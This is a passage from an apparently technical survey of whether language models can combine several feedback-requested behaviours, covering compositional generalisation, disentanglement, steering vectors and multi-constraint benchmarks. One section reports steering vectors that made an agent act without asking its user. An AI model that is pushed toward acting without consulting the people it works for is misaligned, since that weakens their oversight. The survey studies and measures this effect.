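| Tokens joined by the learned "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Learned "and" plus instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |

With the learned "and", the gap is 15.4% for pairs and 28.4% for triples. This may reflect the difficulty of the held-out combinations rather than their novelty. With written instructions, the joint rate fell from 90.7% to 71.8% on the same pairs, a gap of 20.8%, although the researchers had held nothing out for the instructions. Some of the pairs must therefore be harder. Radevski and colleagues point to German with title case, which clashes with the German rule of capitalising all nouns. The tokens learned by imitating the model's response to instructions, so they probably have the same weaknesses.

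The study also leaves out the simplest kind of new pair, in which training has already combined each behaviour with other requirements. Joining "concise" and "cautious" would be easier in that case. In every pair the study counts as unseen, at least one behaviour was never joined to another by "and" in training, much as "jump" appeared only by itself in SCAN.

The triples of familiar behaviours are better evidence. The "and" token was trained only on pairs, so all the triples were new to it, yet it did about as well on them as written instructions did. Radevski and colleagues also trained a version on triples, which scored 85.9%, compared with 83.1% for the original. The 2.8-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much novelty lowered the score. With the larger Qwen3-14B, the version trained only on pairs did slightly better (90.4% against 89.7%), so novelty doesn't seem to have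 lowered the score there.

But the order of the tokens mattered a lot. For triples, the best and worst orders of the same tokens differed by 25.5 points on average, compared with 18.1 points for written instructions. If critiques behave similarly, a model might obey "concise, cautious and candid" but not "candid, cautious and concise".

### Separating novelty from difficulty

A model can score higher on a new combination than on the seen ones when the new combination is easy. In another of CompMCTG's datasets, Bing and Shao held out positive reviews of clothing. GPT-2's average accuracy was 76.5% on the seen combinations and 78.1% on the new one. Its topic accuracy fell from 74.3% to 61.2%, but positive sentiment was so easy to produce that the average still rose.

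The cleanest solution is to compare the same combinations with and without training on them, as Zhang and colleagues did. CompMCTG's Hold-Out split also allows this, because it holds out each combination in turn. CTRL scored 79.1% when training included all the combinations and 75.1% when it left out the one being tested, a relative fall of 5.1%. The drawback is that each set of held-out combinations needs its own training run.

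A cheaper measure counts a joint test only where the model succeeded at each part alone. Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, call this conditional composition success:

conditional success = joint tasks solved, where each part was solved alone / all joint tasks where each part was solved alone

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions twice, once when asked to be concise and once when asked to be cautious, and obeys both times on 800 of them. If it manages both together on 600 of those 800, its conditional success is 75%. The other 200 questions are excluded because the model failed to meet at least one of the requirements even by itself.

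Liu and colleagues applied the measure to robot instructions, such as inspecting exactly two named objects and leaving out a third. GLM-5 got 99.4% of the single constraints right, but its conditional success was 81.8%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved only 64.5% of the joint tasks, yet its conditional success was 100%, so it failed a joint task only when it had also failed at least one of the single constraints in it. These figures are rough because the test had at most 102 groups of joint instructions.

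Nothing in that test was held out of training, so it measures how hard combinations of requirements are to follow, whether new or not. To isolate the effect of novelty, a researcher would compare conditional success on seen and unseen combinations. That comparison can still mislead if the requirements in an unseen combination conflict. For example, a model may write German and title case perfectly when asked for each separately, yet have no good way to do both at once.

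### Tone, caution and honesty

No study from 2026 appears to hold out pairs of subjective traits, such as tone, caution or honesty, from training and test a model on them. Radevski and colleagues chose checkable behaviours to avoid the cost of human judges and the errors of model judges, and left subjective ones to future work. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 171 pairs of personality traits, some of which combined better than others. But it combined the traits using steering vectors, so it doesn't show whether training on some pairs carries over to others.

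The older studies did include sentiment and emotion, which are partly a matter of judgement, but their graders were not very dependable. Zeng and colleagues compared their classifiers with human ratings and found correlations of 0.52 for emotion and 0.39 for dialogue acts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Bing and Shao found a worse case, in which one way of setting their numerical code made Llama 3 8B produce badly degraded text. One sentiment classifier scored this text at 50%, the level of guessing. Another scored it at 91.6%, because it tended to label broken text as positive and so passed every request for a positive review. Errors of this size could easily hide a compositional gap of five points.

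### Training for recombination

Several methods give a model practice at recombining requirements during training. Zhong and colleagues used meta-learning, in a method called Meta-MCTG. Suppose one batch of training texts contains positive reviews about sport in the past tense and negative reviews about films in the present tense. The method makes a trial update on this batch, using a copy of the model. It then tests the copy on other training texts that recombine the same attributes, such as positive film reviews in the past tense. The real update tries to reduce both losses:

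L_total = L(θ; B) + λ · L(θ − α∇L(θ; B); B′)

Here L is the training loss, θ the model's adjustable parameters, B the first batch and B′ the recombined one. After the trial update, the parameters are θ − α∇L(θ; B), where α is the step size. λ sets the weight of the recombined batch.

Meta-MCTG improved accuracy on new combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons, but half of the changes were under 0.6 points. The largest gain was for CTRL on the YELP dataset under ACD, where accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.3% and the gap shrank from 12.7% to 9.1%. The method can't help in the Few-Shot split, where the training data has too few combinations to build a recombined batch.

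DCG instead trains the model to assign a text a higher probability under its true combination of attributes than under an altered one, such as the same act with a different emotion. When Zeng and colleagues removed this part of the training, accuracy on emotion in new combinations fell from 70.7% to 60.4%. However, in the Few-Shot split of Fyelp, DCG's gap was 25.9%, well above CTRL's 14.0%. DCG seems to need a reasonable variety of combinations to learn from.

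The learned "and" brought larger gains. Compared with placing the tokens side by side, it raised the joint rate on pairs with an unfamiliar behaviour from 62.1% to 76.9% and cut the gap for pairs from 23.6% to 15.4%. On triples with an unfamiliar behaviour, the joint rate rose from 33.2% to 59.5%. The ordinary word "and" gave only part of this improvement, so the training itself helped. The learned "and" beat written instructions by only about five points.

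Wider coverage also helps, even when the extra combinations involve other skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) used SKILL-MIX to fine-tune Llama 2 13B on texts that each combined up to three skills. The single-skill texts covered all 101 skills, but the pairs and triples used only 53 of them, all literary or rhetorical. The other 48, which included logic and common sense, appeared only one at a time. The table shows how often the model got full marks when combining these 48.

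| Fine-tuning texts | One skill | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| Single skills | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| Single skills and pairs | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| Single skills, pairs and triples | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% |

Training on single skills nearly doubled success on single skills but barely affected success on combinations of three (triples). Training on combinations of the 53 skills then raised success on triples of the other 48 from 5% to 37%, so the model had learned something general about combining skills. The number of texts doesn't explain the gain, because in a separate comparison, about 8,000 texts that included triples worked better than about 10,000 that stopped at pairs.

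Even after the improvement, this old model gets most combinations of three skills wrong. It gets all three right 37% of the time, about half its per-skill rate of 75%. With four skills, it gets all of them right 9% of the time.

A developer could adapt these methods to an FCP, but would first have to label the critiques by attribute. Meta-MCTG and DCG both rely on labels for each text's attributes, so that training can recombine or alter them. A free-text critique such as "gets to the point but glosses over the risks" has no such labels. A language model could add them, but this would introduce another source of error. Broadening the coverage is simpler, because the developer only has to collect critiques that combine each requirement with many others. The skill experiment suggests that those critiques needn't include the exact combination a user will later ask for.

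## Disentanglement: whether behaviours can vary independently

Practice at combining requirements may not be enough if two of them depend on the same mechanism inside the model. Suppose a model has learned to be brief only by leaving out warnings. Asking it to be concise will then make it less cautious, even if the critique also asks for caution. The third premise in the case for answering yes is that behaviours can vary independently, so that the model can shorten an answer without weakening the warning. Researchers call a representation that allows this separate control "disentangled". They have studied disentanglement mostly in image models, where they can set every property of a picture exactly.

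### Shape, colour and the case for separate factors

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) describe the usual setup, in which a picture x comes from a few underlying factors z₁, z₂ and so on, such as an object's shape and colour. A model turns the picture into a list of numbers r(x), its representation. The representation is disentangled if a change in one factor changes only one part of r(x). The field has no accepted formal definition of disentanglement, but most proposed definitions are meant to capture this idea.

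Suppose a set of pictures shows squares and pills in red and blue. We can code shape as 1 for a square and 2 for a pill, and colour as 1 for red and 2 for blue. One model might store shape and colour as separate numbers, while another stores their sum and difference.

| Picture | Disentangled code (shape, colour) | Entangled code (sum, difference) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Blue square | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
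| Red pill | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Blue pill | (2, 2) | (4, 0) |

The two codes contain the same information, but turning a red square blue changes one number in the disentangled code and both numbers in the entangled one.

Suppose training includes every picture except the blue pill. In the disentangled code the blue pill is (2, 2), and the training pictures already included a 2 in each position. In the entangled code it is (4, 0), and no training picture had a 4. Many researchers therefore expected disentangled models to handle new combinations easily, since such a model has to learn each factor only once and can then combine their values in any way. A language model that kept length separate from caution could learn brevity from "concise and correct" and caution from "cautious and polite", then use both for the ibuprofen question.

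### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Researchers first hoped that models would find the factors by themselves, from pictures without labels. Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. A simple case shows why. Suppose a picture depends on two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, which both follow the standard bell curve. Define two new factors:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

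u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The new factors, u₁ and u₂, are also independent and follow the standard bell curve, so a generator that starts from them can produce exactly the same pictures in the same proportions. A method given only the pictures can't identify the real pair, and a representation that separates z₁ from z₂ will mix u₁ with u₂. The theorem extends this to two or more independent continuous factors, whatever their distributions, and shows that there are always infinitely many alternative sets in which every new factor depends on all the old ones.

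Disentanglement may still work in practice despite the proof, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. The proof also concerns unlabelled data, whereas a critique is a kind of label. A critic who writes "concise but careless" tells the model that length and caution are different things. The theorem is therefore not a direct obstacle to a feedback-conditional policy. It is a stronger argument against expecting a network to separate behaviours into factors without help.

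Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods for learning disentangled representations. All were versions of the variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a picture into a few numbers and a decoder network redraws the picture from them. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six settings per method, 50 random starting points and seven sets of pictures. The settings and the random starting point seemed to matter more than the method. They could not pick out the well-disentangled models without labels, and they found no sign that disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks, one of the main benefits people had expected.

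### Disentangled models that still failed

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained autoencoders on artificial pictures, leaving out some combinations of factors, then tested whether the models could redraw pictures with those combinations. One set showed simple shapes that varied in size, rotation and position.

The tests differed in how much the researchers left out of the training data. An easy test removed one narrow combination of all the factors, such as small ellipses on the right of the picture within a certain range of rotations. A harder test removed every example that combined particular values of two factors, such as all squares on one side of the picture, whatever their size or rotation. Highly disentangled models passed the easy test but failed the harder one. The result was the same when Montero and colleagues skipped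 the encoder and gave the decoder perfectly disentangled factors.

For critiques, the easy test resembles training on every combination except "concise, cautious, candid, polite and clear". The model would still see "concise" with "cautious" in many other critiques. In the harder test, it would never see the two together during training. Text generators showed a similar pattern in CompMCTG, where success on new combinations fell as training covered fewer combinations.

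A follow-up by Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), *Lost in Latent Space*, sets out two possible causes. The encoder might encode an unfamiliar picture as the wrong numbers, or the decoder might produce the wrong picture from the right numbers. The paper also describes Schott and colleagues' 2021 comparison of 17 learning approaches, in which models had moderate success on some artificial pictures and much less on realistic ones.

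### Later layers that remix the factors

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, studied the decoder on its own. Their network received two coordinates, x and y, through separate inputs, and had to draw a soft white blob at that point. In the training pictures, the blobs' positions covered a square ring around a large hole. Every value of x and every value of y occurred in training, but not the pairs that would put a blob in the hole.

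When the researchers asked for a blob there, the networks largely failed, no matter how the researchers encoded the coordinates. They typically drew several blobs, some at the right horizontal position and others at the right vertical position. The networks had memorised the training pictures and were overlaying them.

To find out where the factors became mixed, Liang and colleagues scored each layer:

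factorization = 1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

Here g_xx measures how strongly the layer's activity responds to a small change in x, g_yy does the same for y, and g_xy measures the overlap between the two responses. The score is 1 when the responses don't overlap and 0.5 when they are identical. The score fell gradually through the network, so later layers were undoing the separation present in the inputs.

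Liang and colleagues solved the problem by making the network represent each coordinate in the space of the picture itself. A value of x alone corresponds to a vertical stripe, a value of y to a horizontal stripe, and the blob belongs where the stripes cross. They did this either by changing the network's design and adding a penalty during training, or by choosing the training pictures carefully. The networks then learned, from little data, to draw blobs in the hole.

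A language model could fail in the same way. After reading a critique, it might represent "concise" and "cautious" separately but still rely on familiar answers when it writes. For example, it might briefly approve taking ibuprofen and then add a long standard warning, copying each half from a different kind of training answer. The experiment used one small artificial task, so it shows only that separate factors aren't enough, and provides little evidence about how often large language models fail like this.

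### Factors that interact

Colour and shape are easy to vary independently, because painting a square red doesn't alter its outline. Critiques often interact, meaning that a change in one alters the effect of another. For example, a good warning can list every risky tablet in a 300-word answer but has room for only one in a 50-word answer.

Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, whose component stores each property under its own label, point out that disentangled models have particular trouble when factors interact. Their component represents an object as a sum:

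O = Σⱼ rⱼ ⊗ fⱼ

Each rⱼ is a label such as "colour", each fⱼ is a value such as "red", and ⊗ combines the two into a grid of numbers. The labels are at right angles to each other, so multiplying O by the label for colour returns only "red". The component can then change the colour without changing the shape.

In their 2026 tests, a network had to copy one object while taking a single property, such as colour, from another. To make properties interact, the researchers added an extra number to each object, such as the sum of its size and position, or a random mixture of its shape and colour. Their component still outperformed ordinary layers, but they reported average errors, so it is unclear how often all of an object's properties were correct. The component also depends on a hand-made list of properties, and nobody has a comparable list for a critique such as "gets to the point but glosses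 over the risks".

### How a steering vector works

In a language model, the representation consists of activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model reads and writes. Researchers can't set these as neatly as the coordinates of a blob, but they can push them in a chosen direction with a steering vector. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions twice, once with an instruction to show a trait and once with an instruction to avoid it.
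2. The researchers record the activations at one layer and average them over each response.
3. They subtract the average for responses without the trait from the average for responses with it. The difference is the steering vector v.
4. When the model answers a new question, they add the vector to the activations h at that layer, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + α · v

Researchers can use this to test the third premise inside the model. If two behaviours are separate, adding both vectors should produce both behaviours at about their usual strength.

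Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. If the vectors for two traits have a similarity of 0.75, pushing the activations one unit along the first also moves them 0.75 units along the second. Vectors at right angles don't have this direct overlap, but later layers can still mix their effects, as they did in the blob experiment.

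### All pairs of 19 traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, a July 2026 audit, is the widest test of pairs so far. It tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, including humorous, somber, assertive and sycophantic, in Qwen3-8B. For each pair, the researchers added both traits' vectors at the same layer, each at a strength of 2.5, the highest they used. Another language model then scored each trait from 0 to 100.

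They compared the scores in each pair with the scores for each trait steered alone. A pair was constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell by more than 20 points. One trait was dominant if it scored at least 50 while the other fell by more than 20. A pair was destructive if both traits fell by more than 20. (These definitions overlap. If both traits fell from 90 to 60, the pair would fit the last two.)

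The researchers also separated default traits, which the model showed strongly without steering, from steerable ones, which it showed mainly when steered.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Constructive | One trait dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two default traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One default, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 |

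Only 37% of the pairs combined well. Among pairs of two steerable traits, 29% did, and a third lost much of both traits. No pair that included a default trait lost much of both. When a default trait and a steerable trait combined badly, the default trait persisted and the steerable one weakened. If the same pattern held for critiques, a model that is cautious by default would stay cautious but fail to be concise when told to be "concise and cautious".

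That pattern rests on few traits, though. Only three of the 19 were defaults for Qwen3-8B, and all 51 pairs with a default trait draw on those three. The audit also had no control with random vectors of the same size, so it is hard to tell whether two traits interfered with each other or whether applying two large vectors disrupted the model. Some pairs may also clash in meaning. A writer can struggle to be humorous and somber in the same reply, so a model's failure to do both wouldn't show that it had tangled two separable factors.

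### Two writing styles at once

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tuned the strengths more carefully. They made vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions, and chose each vector's layer and strength to express the trait as strongly as possible while keeping the text coherent. They then compared several ways of adding two vectors. The table shows how coherent the text was and how far the average trait score fell compared with steering one trait at a time. Both scales run from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated text with a coherence score below 75 as partly incoherent.

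| How the vectors combine | Qwen2.5-7B: fall in trait score | Qwen2.5-7B: coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: fall in trait score | Llama 3.1 8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then added | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Added at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
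| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Subbiah and colleagues describe the loss as at least 15%. It ranged from 15.7 to 40.1 points, or from about 22% to 52% relative to the single-trait scores.

Part of the loss comes from dilution. Averaging two vectors halves the push from each, which preserves coherence but weakens both traits. Adding both at full strength avoids dilution, but the text then tends to fall apart, probably because each vector alone was already close to the strongest push the model could take. Removing the overlap between the vectors didn't solve the problem either. The method subtracts from the second vector the part that points along the first:

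v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂ · v̂₁) v̂₁

Here v̂₁ is the first vector scaled to length 1. The method works only when both traits use the same layer. For the other pairs, it was the same as adding the vectors at different layers. So the result doesn't rule out overlap as a cause, but it suggests that correcting the angle between two vectors isn't enough.

Even single vectors were less general than a true factor should be. Their effects often changed when the task changed from short questions to writing emails and summaries. Traits that shape a whole text, such as formal tone, were among the easiest to steer, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Being "concise" may also shape a whole text, but being "candid" can depend on one sentence about the kidneys.

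### Five traits and one axis

Two vectors can also point in different directions and still produce the same behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) looked for five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B when it worked as an agent with tools to search the web, run code and ask the user questions. Yap trained a simple classifier to recognise each trait from features of the activations, then converted the classifier's weights into a steering vector, rather than subtracting averages.

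The table shows each vector's effect at strength 2 in 50 scenarios. The figures are Cohen's d, the change in the average divided by the typical spread between scenarios. A value of about 0.8 or more usually counts as large.

| Vector added | Autonomy | Deference | Tool use | Risk-taking | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | −0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Deference | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
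| Tool use | 0.68 | −0.68 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 | −0.49 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0.25 | 0.47 | −0.52 |

Every vector made the model more likely to act without asking the user, whereas if the traits were disentangled, each vector would mainly change its own trait. The persistence vector lowered persistence, and the deference vector lowered deference. Yap concludes that the model has one main axis, from asking to acting, with smaller differences between the traits. Those differences appeared in the model's choice of tools. With the autonomy vector, 48% of its tool calls ran code, while with a stronger push along the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches.

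The five vectors were almost perpendicular, with a highest cosine similarity of 0.086. Most acted at different layers, which makes the angles hard to interpret. But the vectors for tool use and risk calibration came from the same layer, and both reduced the model's requests for help despite a similarity of −0.065. Nearly perpendicular vectors therefore don't guarantee that behaviours can vary independently.

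The measurements exaggerate the pattern somewhat. Yap scored both autonomy and deference by whether the model asked the user anything, so those two scores have to mirror each other. But Yap counted tool use and risk-taking separately, and both still rose under every vector. Richer measurements might separate traits that look alike when judged only by which tools a model used.

### Personality vectors that add predictably

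In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result with vectors for ten personality traits. They held the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. At the layer that worked best, the agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, while the extraversion score stayed between 84.2 and 86.1.

They also added the vectors for inventive and nervous together and measured a third trait, careless.

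| Vectors at strength 1 | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Combining the two vectors lowered each intended trait by less than a point. The nervous vector also made the model more careless, but the combined effect was predictable from the separate ones. The two vectors raised carelessness by 0.7 and 7.7 points separately and by 8.4 points, the sum of the two, together. A developer who knows about such a side effect can plan for it.

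Some pairs of vectors were not close to perpendicular. The vectors for calm and dependable had a similarity of 0.751, and those for outgoing and careless had 0.635. Feng and colleagues suggest that these similarities reflect stereotypes in the training text. Because of the overlap, a developer who asks for an outgoing assistant may get a careless one.

The combinations that worked were few and used fairly weak steering. Compassion scored 90.8 without any steering, so it had little room to rise, and nervousness reached only 44.8 in the pair. That pair would not count as constructive in the audit, which requires both traits to score at least 50. The audit used a strength of 2.5 and covered every pair of its traits. Strengths aren't strictly comparable between models, because they multiply vectors of different lengths, but the effects plausibly add up when steering is weak and not when it is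 strong.

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, suggest why vectors fail together and offer a partial remedy. A vector learned from ordinary activations may point the wrong way once another vector has shifted those activations. The researchers therefore trained their vectors in sequence, using both ordinary activations and activations that the earlier vectors had shifted by varying amounts. They then tried to make Llama 3 8B simultaneously more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. A judge scored each trait from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and a large rise suggests that the writing has degraded.

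| Steering | Extraversion (goal: up) | Neuroticism (goal: up) | Agreeableness (goal: down) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The vectors trained separately hardly changed the personality and badly damaged the text. Training them in sequence achieved all three changes with much less damage. It also reduced the correlations between the vectors, making the traits easier to separate. But the improvement came from training the later vectors to work with the earlier ones, so the method is closer to training on a combination than to handling a new one.

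### From steering to critiques

Behaviours that interfere when combined through steering vectors may not interfere when a model reads a critique. A steering vector applies the same push throughout an answer, whatever the model has already written. At high strength, two vectors together may produce activations that no ordinary text would cause. When a model reads a critique, it can respond differently from one sentence to the next. For example, it can put the warning about ibuprofen first and be brief in the rest. Radevski and colleagues found that steering tokens, which enter through the prompt, combined well in many of the pairs they tested. Running the audit's 171 pairs with written instructions would show how much of the interference comes from using steering vectors, but no published study appears to have done this.

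Success on a combination doesn't show that a model can vary the two behaviours independently either. A model may follow "concise and cautious" smoothly because it has learned the style of a pharmacy label, which is both, without having separate control over length and caution. Its success with that pair would be little evidence that it could follow "concise and candid", just as perfect blobs inside the training ring were no evidence of how the model would perform in the hole.

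The third premise requires only that the model show both traits when a critique names both. A model with partly entangled factors may manage that, even though critiques can change traits they don't mention. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, for example, the negative critique also made answers longer.

A developer can measure this without looking inside the model, by comparing two rates:

cost to caution = share of cautious answers after "cautious" − share of cautious answers after "concise and cautious"

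If the share of cautious responses is 95% without "concise" and 80% with it, adding "concise" lowers caution by 15 points. Repeating the test with "candid", "polite" and other critiques would show whether caution holds up in general or only in familiar combinations. Some of the drop may come from the task, since a 50-word limit leaves less room for a warning. Careful human writers could provide a baseline. If their share falls by 10 points under the same limit, the model's own difficulty accounts for roughly the other 5.

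## Many requirements at once

A model that can vary its behaviours independently may still fail when a critique lists eight of them. The fourth premise in the case for yes is that the share of responses that meet every requirement (the joint rate) stays high as the number of requirements (the load) grows.

Several benchmarks measure the effect of load by adding requirements to ordinary instructions, but none controls which combinations the models saw in training. Load and novelty also tend to rise together, because a random set of eight requirements is much more likely to be new than a random pair. These benchmarks therefore don't show how much of a fall in the joint rate comes from novelty. The steering-token experiment by Radevski and colleagues did control the combinations, and it suggests that load matters more. Qwen3-8B's joint rate fell by 7.8 points from pairs to triples, and novelty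 explains about 2.8 of those points.

### The arithmetic of joint success

Suppose a response meets requirement i with probability pᵢ. If successes are independent, so that meeting one requirement makes the others no more or less likely, the joint rate is a product:

joint rate = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ

Three requirements at 95% each give 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, and ten at 99% each give 0.90. Without independence, the joint rate still has to stay between the limits given earlier, which take this form when the rates differ:

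1 − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) ≤ joint rate ≤ smallest pᵢ

The joint rate is at its lower limit when each failure occurs in a different response, and at its upper limit when all the failures occur in responses that fail the hardest requirement.

| Rate for each requirement | Requirements | Lowest possible joint rate | Joint rate if independent | Highest possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 70% | 73% | 90% |
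| 90% | 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 3 | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| 95% | 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 3 | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 90% | 99% |

When failures are rare, the product of the individual rates is very close to the lowest possible joint rate. Multiplying high rates therefore gives a cautious estimate, because dependence between failures can raise the joint rate a good deal but can hardly lower it. For a joint rate of 95%, each of three independent requirements would still have to be met 98.3% of the time, rising to 99.5% for ten requirements and 99.7% for twenty.

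These rates have to come from tests with the same number of requirements. A model that is concise 99% of the time when asked only to be concise may be concise less often when given nine other requirements as well. Adding requirements can therefore lower the joint rate in two ways, by making each requirement harder to meet and by giving the model more chances to miss one.

### One to twelve requirements

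Both effects appear in Constraint Saturation Evaluation, the August 2026 benchmark in which Vasileva gave fifteen models up to twelve requirements at a time, all of them checkable by a program. One request asks for a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight characters and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". (That one is impossible as it stands if "renewable" has to appear, but the checks cover only the listed requirements.)

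With one requirement, the models succeeded 70.7% of the time on average. With eight, they met about 41% of the individual requirements but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. With twelve, the rates were 29.2% and 1.4%. A simple formula fits the per-requirement rate at load k:

per-requirement rate ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each added requirement thus lowered the models' rate by about 8% of its current value. Vasileva fitted the formula on loads of one to eight requirements, and it predicted the averages for nine to twelve with a mean error of 0.2 points. The requirements' average difficulty when given alone was about the same at every load, so harder requirements at higher loads don't explain the decline.

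GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met 98.4% of requirements given alone, 80.2% in sets of eight and 53.0% in sets of twelve. Its rate of meeting all requirements jointly fell below 50% at seven requirements. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below 50% at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer.

Success rates fell much more for some requirements than for others. The table compares each requirement's average success rate when it is given alone with its average across all loads.

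| Requirement | Alone | All loads |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Begin each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |

All six look easy or fairly easy alone, so testing them one at a time would give little warning of the differences. Success rates fell about twice as fast for requirements on a text's structure as for requirements on its words. Vasileva attributes this to how much the model has to keep track of. Including the word "solar" takes one decision, while counting sentences continues until the text ends. In support, the requirements whose success rates fell fastest tended to be those that models often nearly met, such as by writing 48 words instead of 50.

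The number of requirements a model can handle depends heavily on what they are. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small older model, lists of rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, but only up to 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. Kutomanov also describes an experiment in which Eliav gave five models 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. By 80 rules, almost every response from each model broke at least one. Kutomanov's word rules are independent and equally simple, unlike the instructions in most benchmarks, where a longer list also changes the mix of instructions and makes the task itself harder.

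### Requirements that no response can meet

Vasileva also included 444 impossible prompts, whose requirements contradict each other, to find out which ones models give up. No response met every requirement, as expected, but the choices followed a pattern:

- When a required word contained a forbidden letter, models included the word in at least 73% of cases and avoided the letter in at most 7%.
- When a prompt both banned digits and asked for numbers in digits, models usually kept the ban (84–91%) and almost never supplied the numbers.
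- When sentences had to alternate between short and long but also grow steadily longer, models alternated in 56% of cases and kept the steady growth in 7%.

Adding requirements barely changed the outcome of the conflict between the word and the letter. Models kept the required word in 82–89% of cases when the prompt had four to eight requirements in total.

However, the requirements that models drop in a direct conflict aren't always the ones they fail fastest as more requirements are added. One prompt banned the letter "r" and also asked the model to rank animals such as rabbits and ravens. Models ranked the animals correctly in 33% of cases and avoided the letter in 7%, although letter avoidance had held up well as requirements were added and ranking hadn't. This comparison rests on only three prompts. Still, a developer can't safely assume that if models reliably follow a requirement in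 long lists, they will also follow it when it conflicts with another.

### Planning, correcting and retrying

Vasileva found that asking three models to plan first made no consistent difference compared with a control that had the same token allowance but no plan. GPT-5.5's joint rate fell below 50% at seven requirements with a plan and at eight without one.

Letting models check and revise their answers raised the joint rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus.

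In another test, three models had five attempts at each request, and the request counted as a success if any attempt met all the requirements. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that succeeds 30% of the time would then succeed within five attempts 83% of the time, a gain of 53 points. The largest gains at any load were only 22 to 24 points. The attempts nearly always differed in wording, but the models kept failing the same requests. Developers can get even these gains only if they have a way to identify the successful attempt. A program can do that for word counts, but developers have no such program for candour.

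Allowing more tokens for reasoning clearly improved results. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its limit was raised to 16,384. With a larger limit, DeepSeek's joint rate fell below 50% at five requirements instead of three. The benchmark probably underrates other models that reason at length too.

Outside feedback may help more than self-correction. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) tested six models on programming tasks, and their success rate fell from 54.5% with one constraint to 18.8% with several. Four rounds of feedback on the violations raised the share of individual requirements met from 63.0% to 83.4%. A critique that names the fault gives a model information it may not find by rereading its own answer, but here too something has to detect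 the fault first.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, which would make the joint rate, the rate of meeting every requirement at once, roughly the product of the individual rates. The averages at eight requirements don't fit this conclusion, because the product would be 0.41⁸, or about 0.08%, and the measured joint rate is 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

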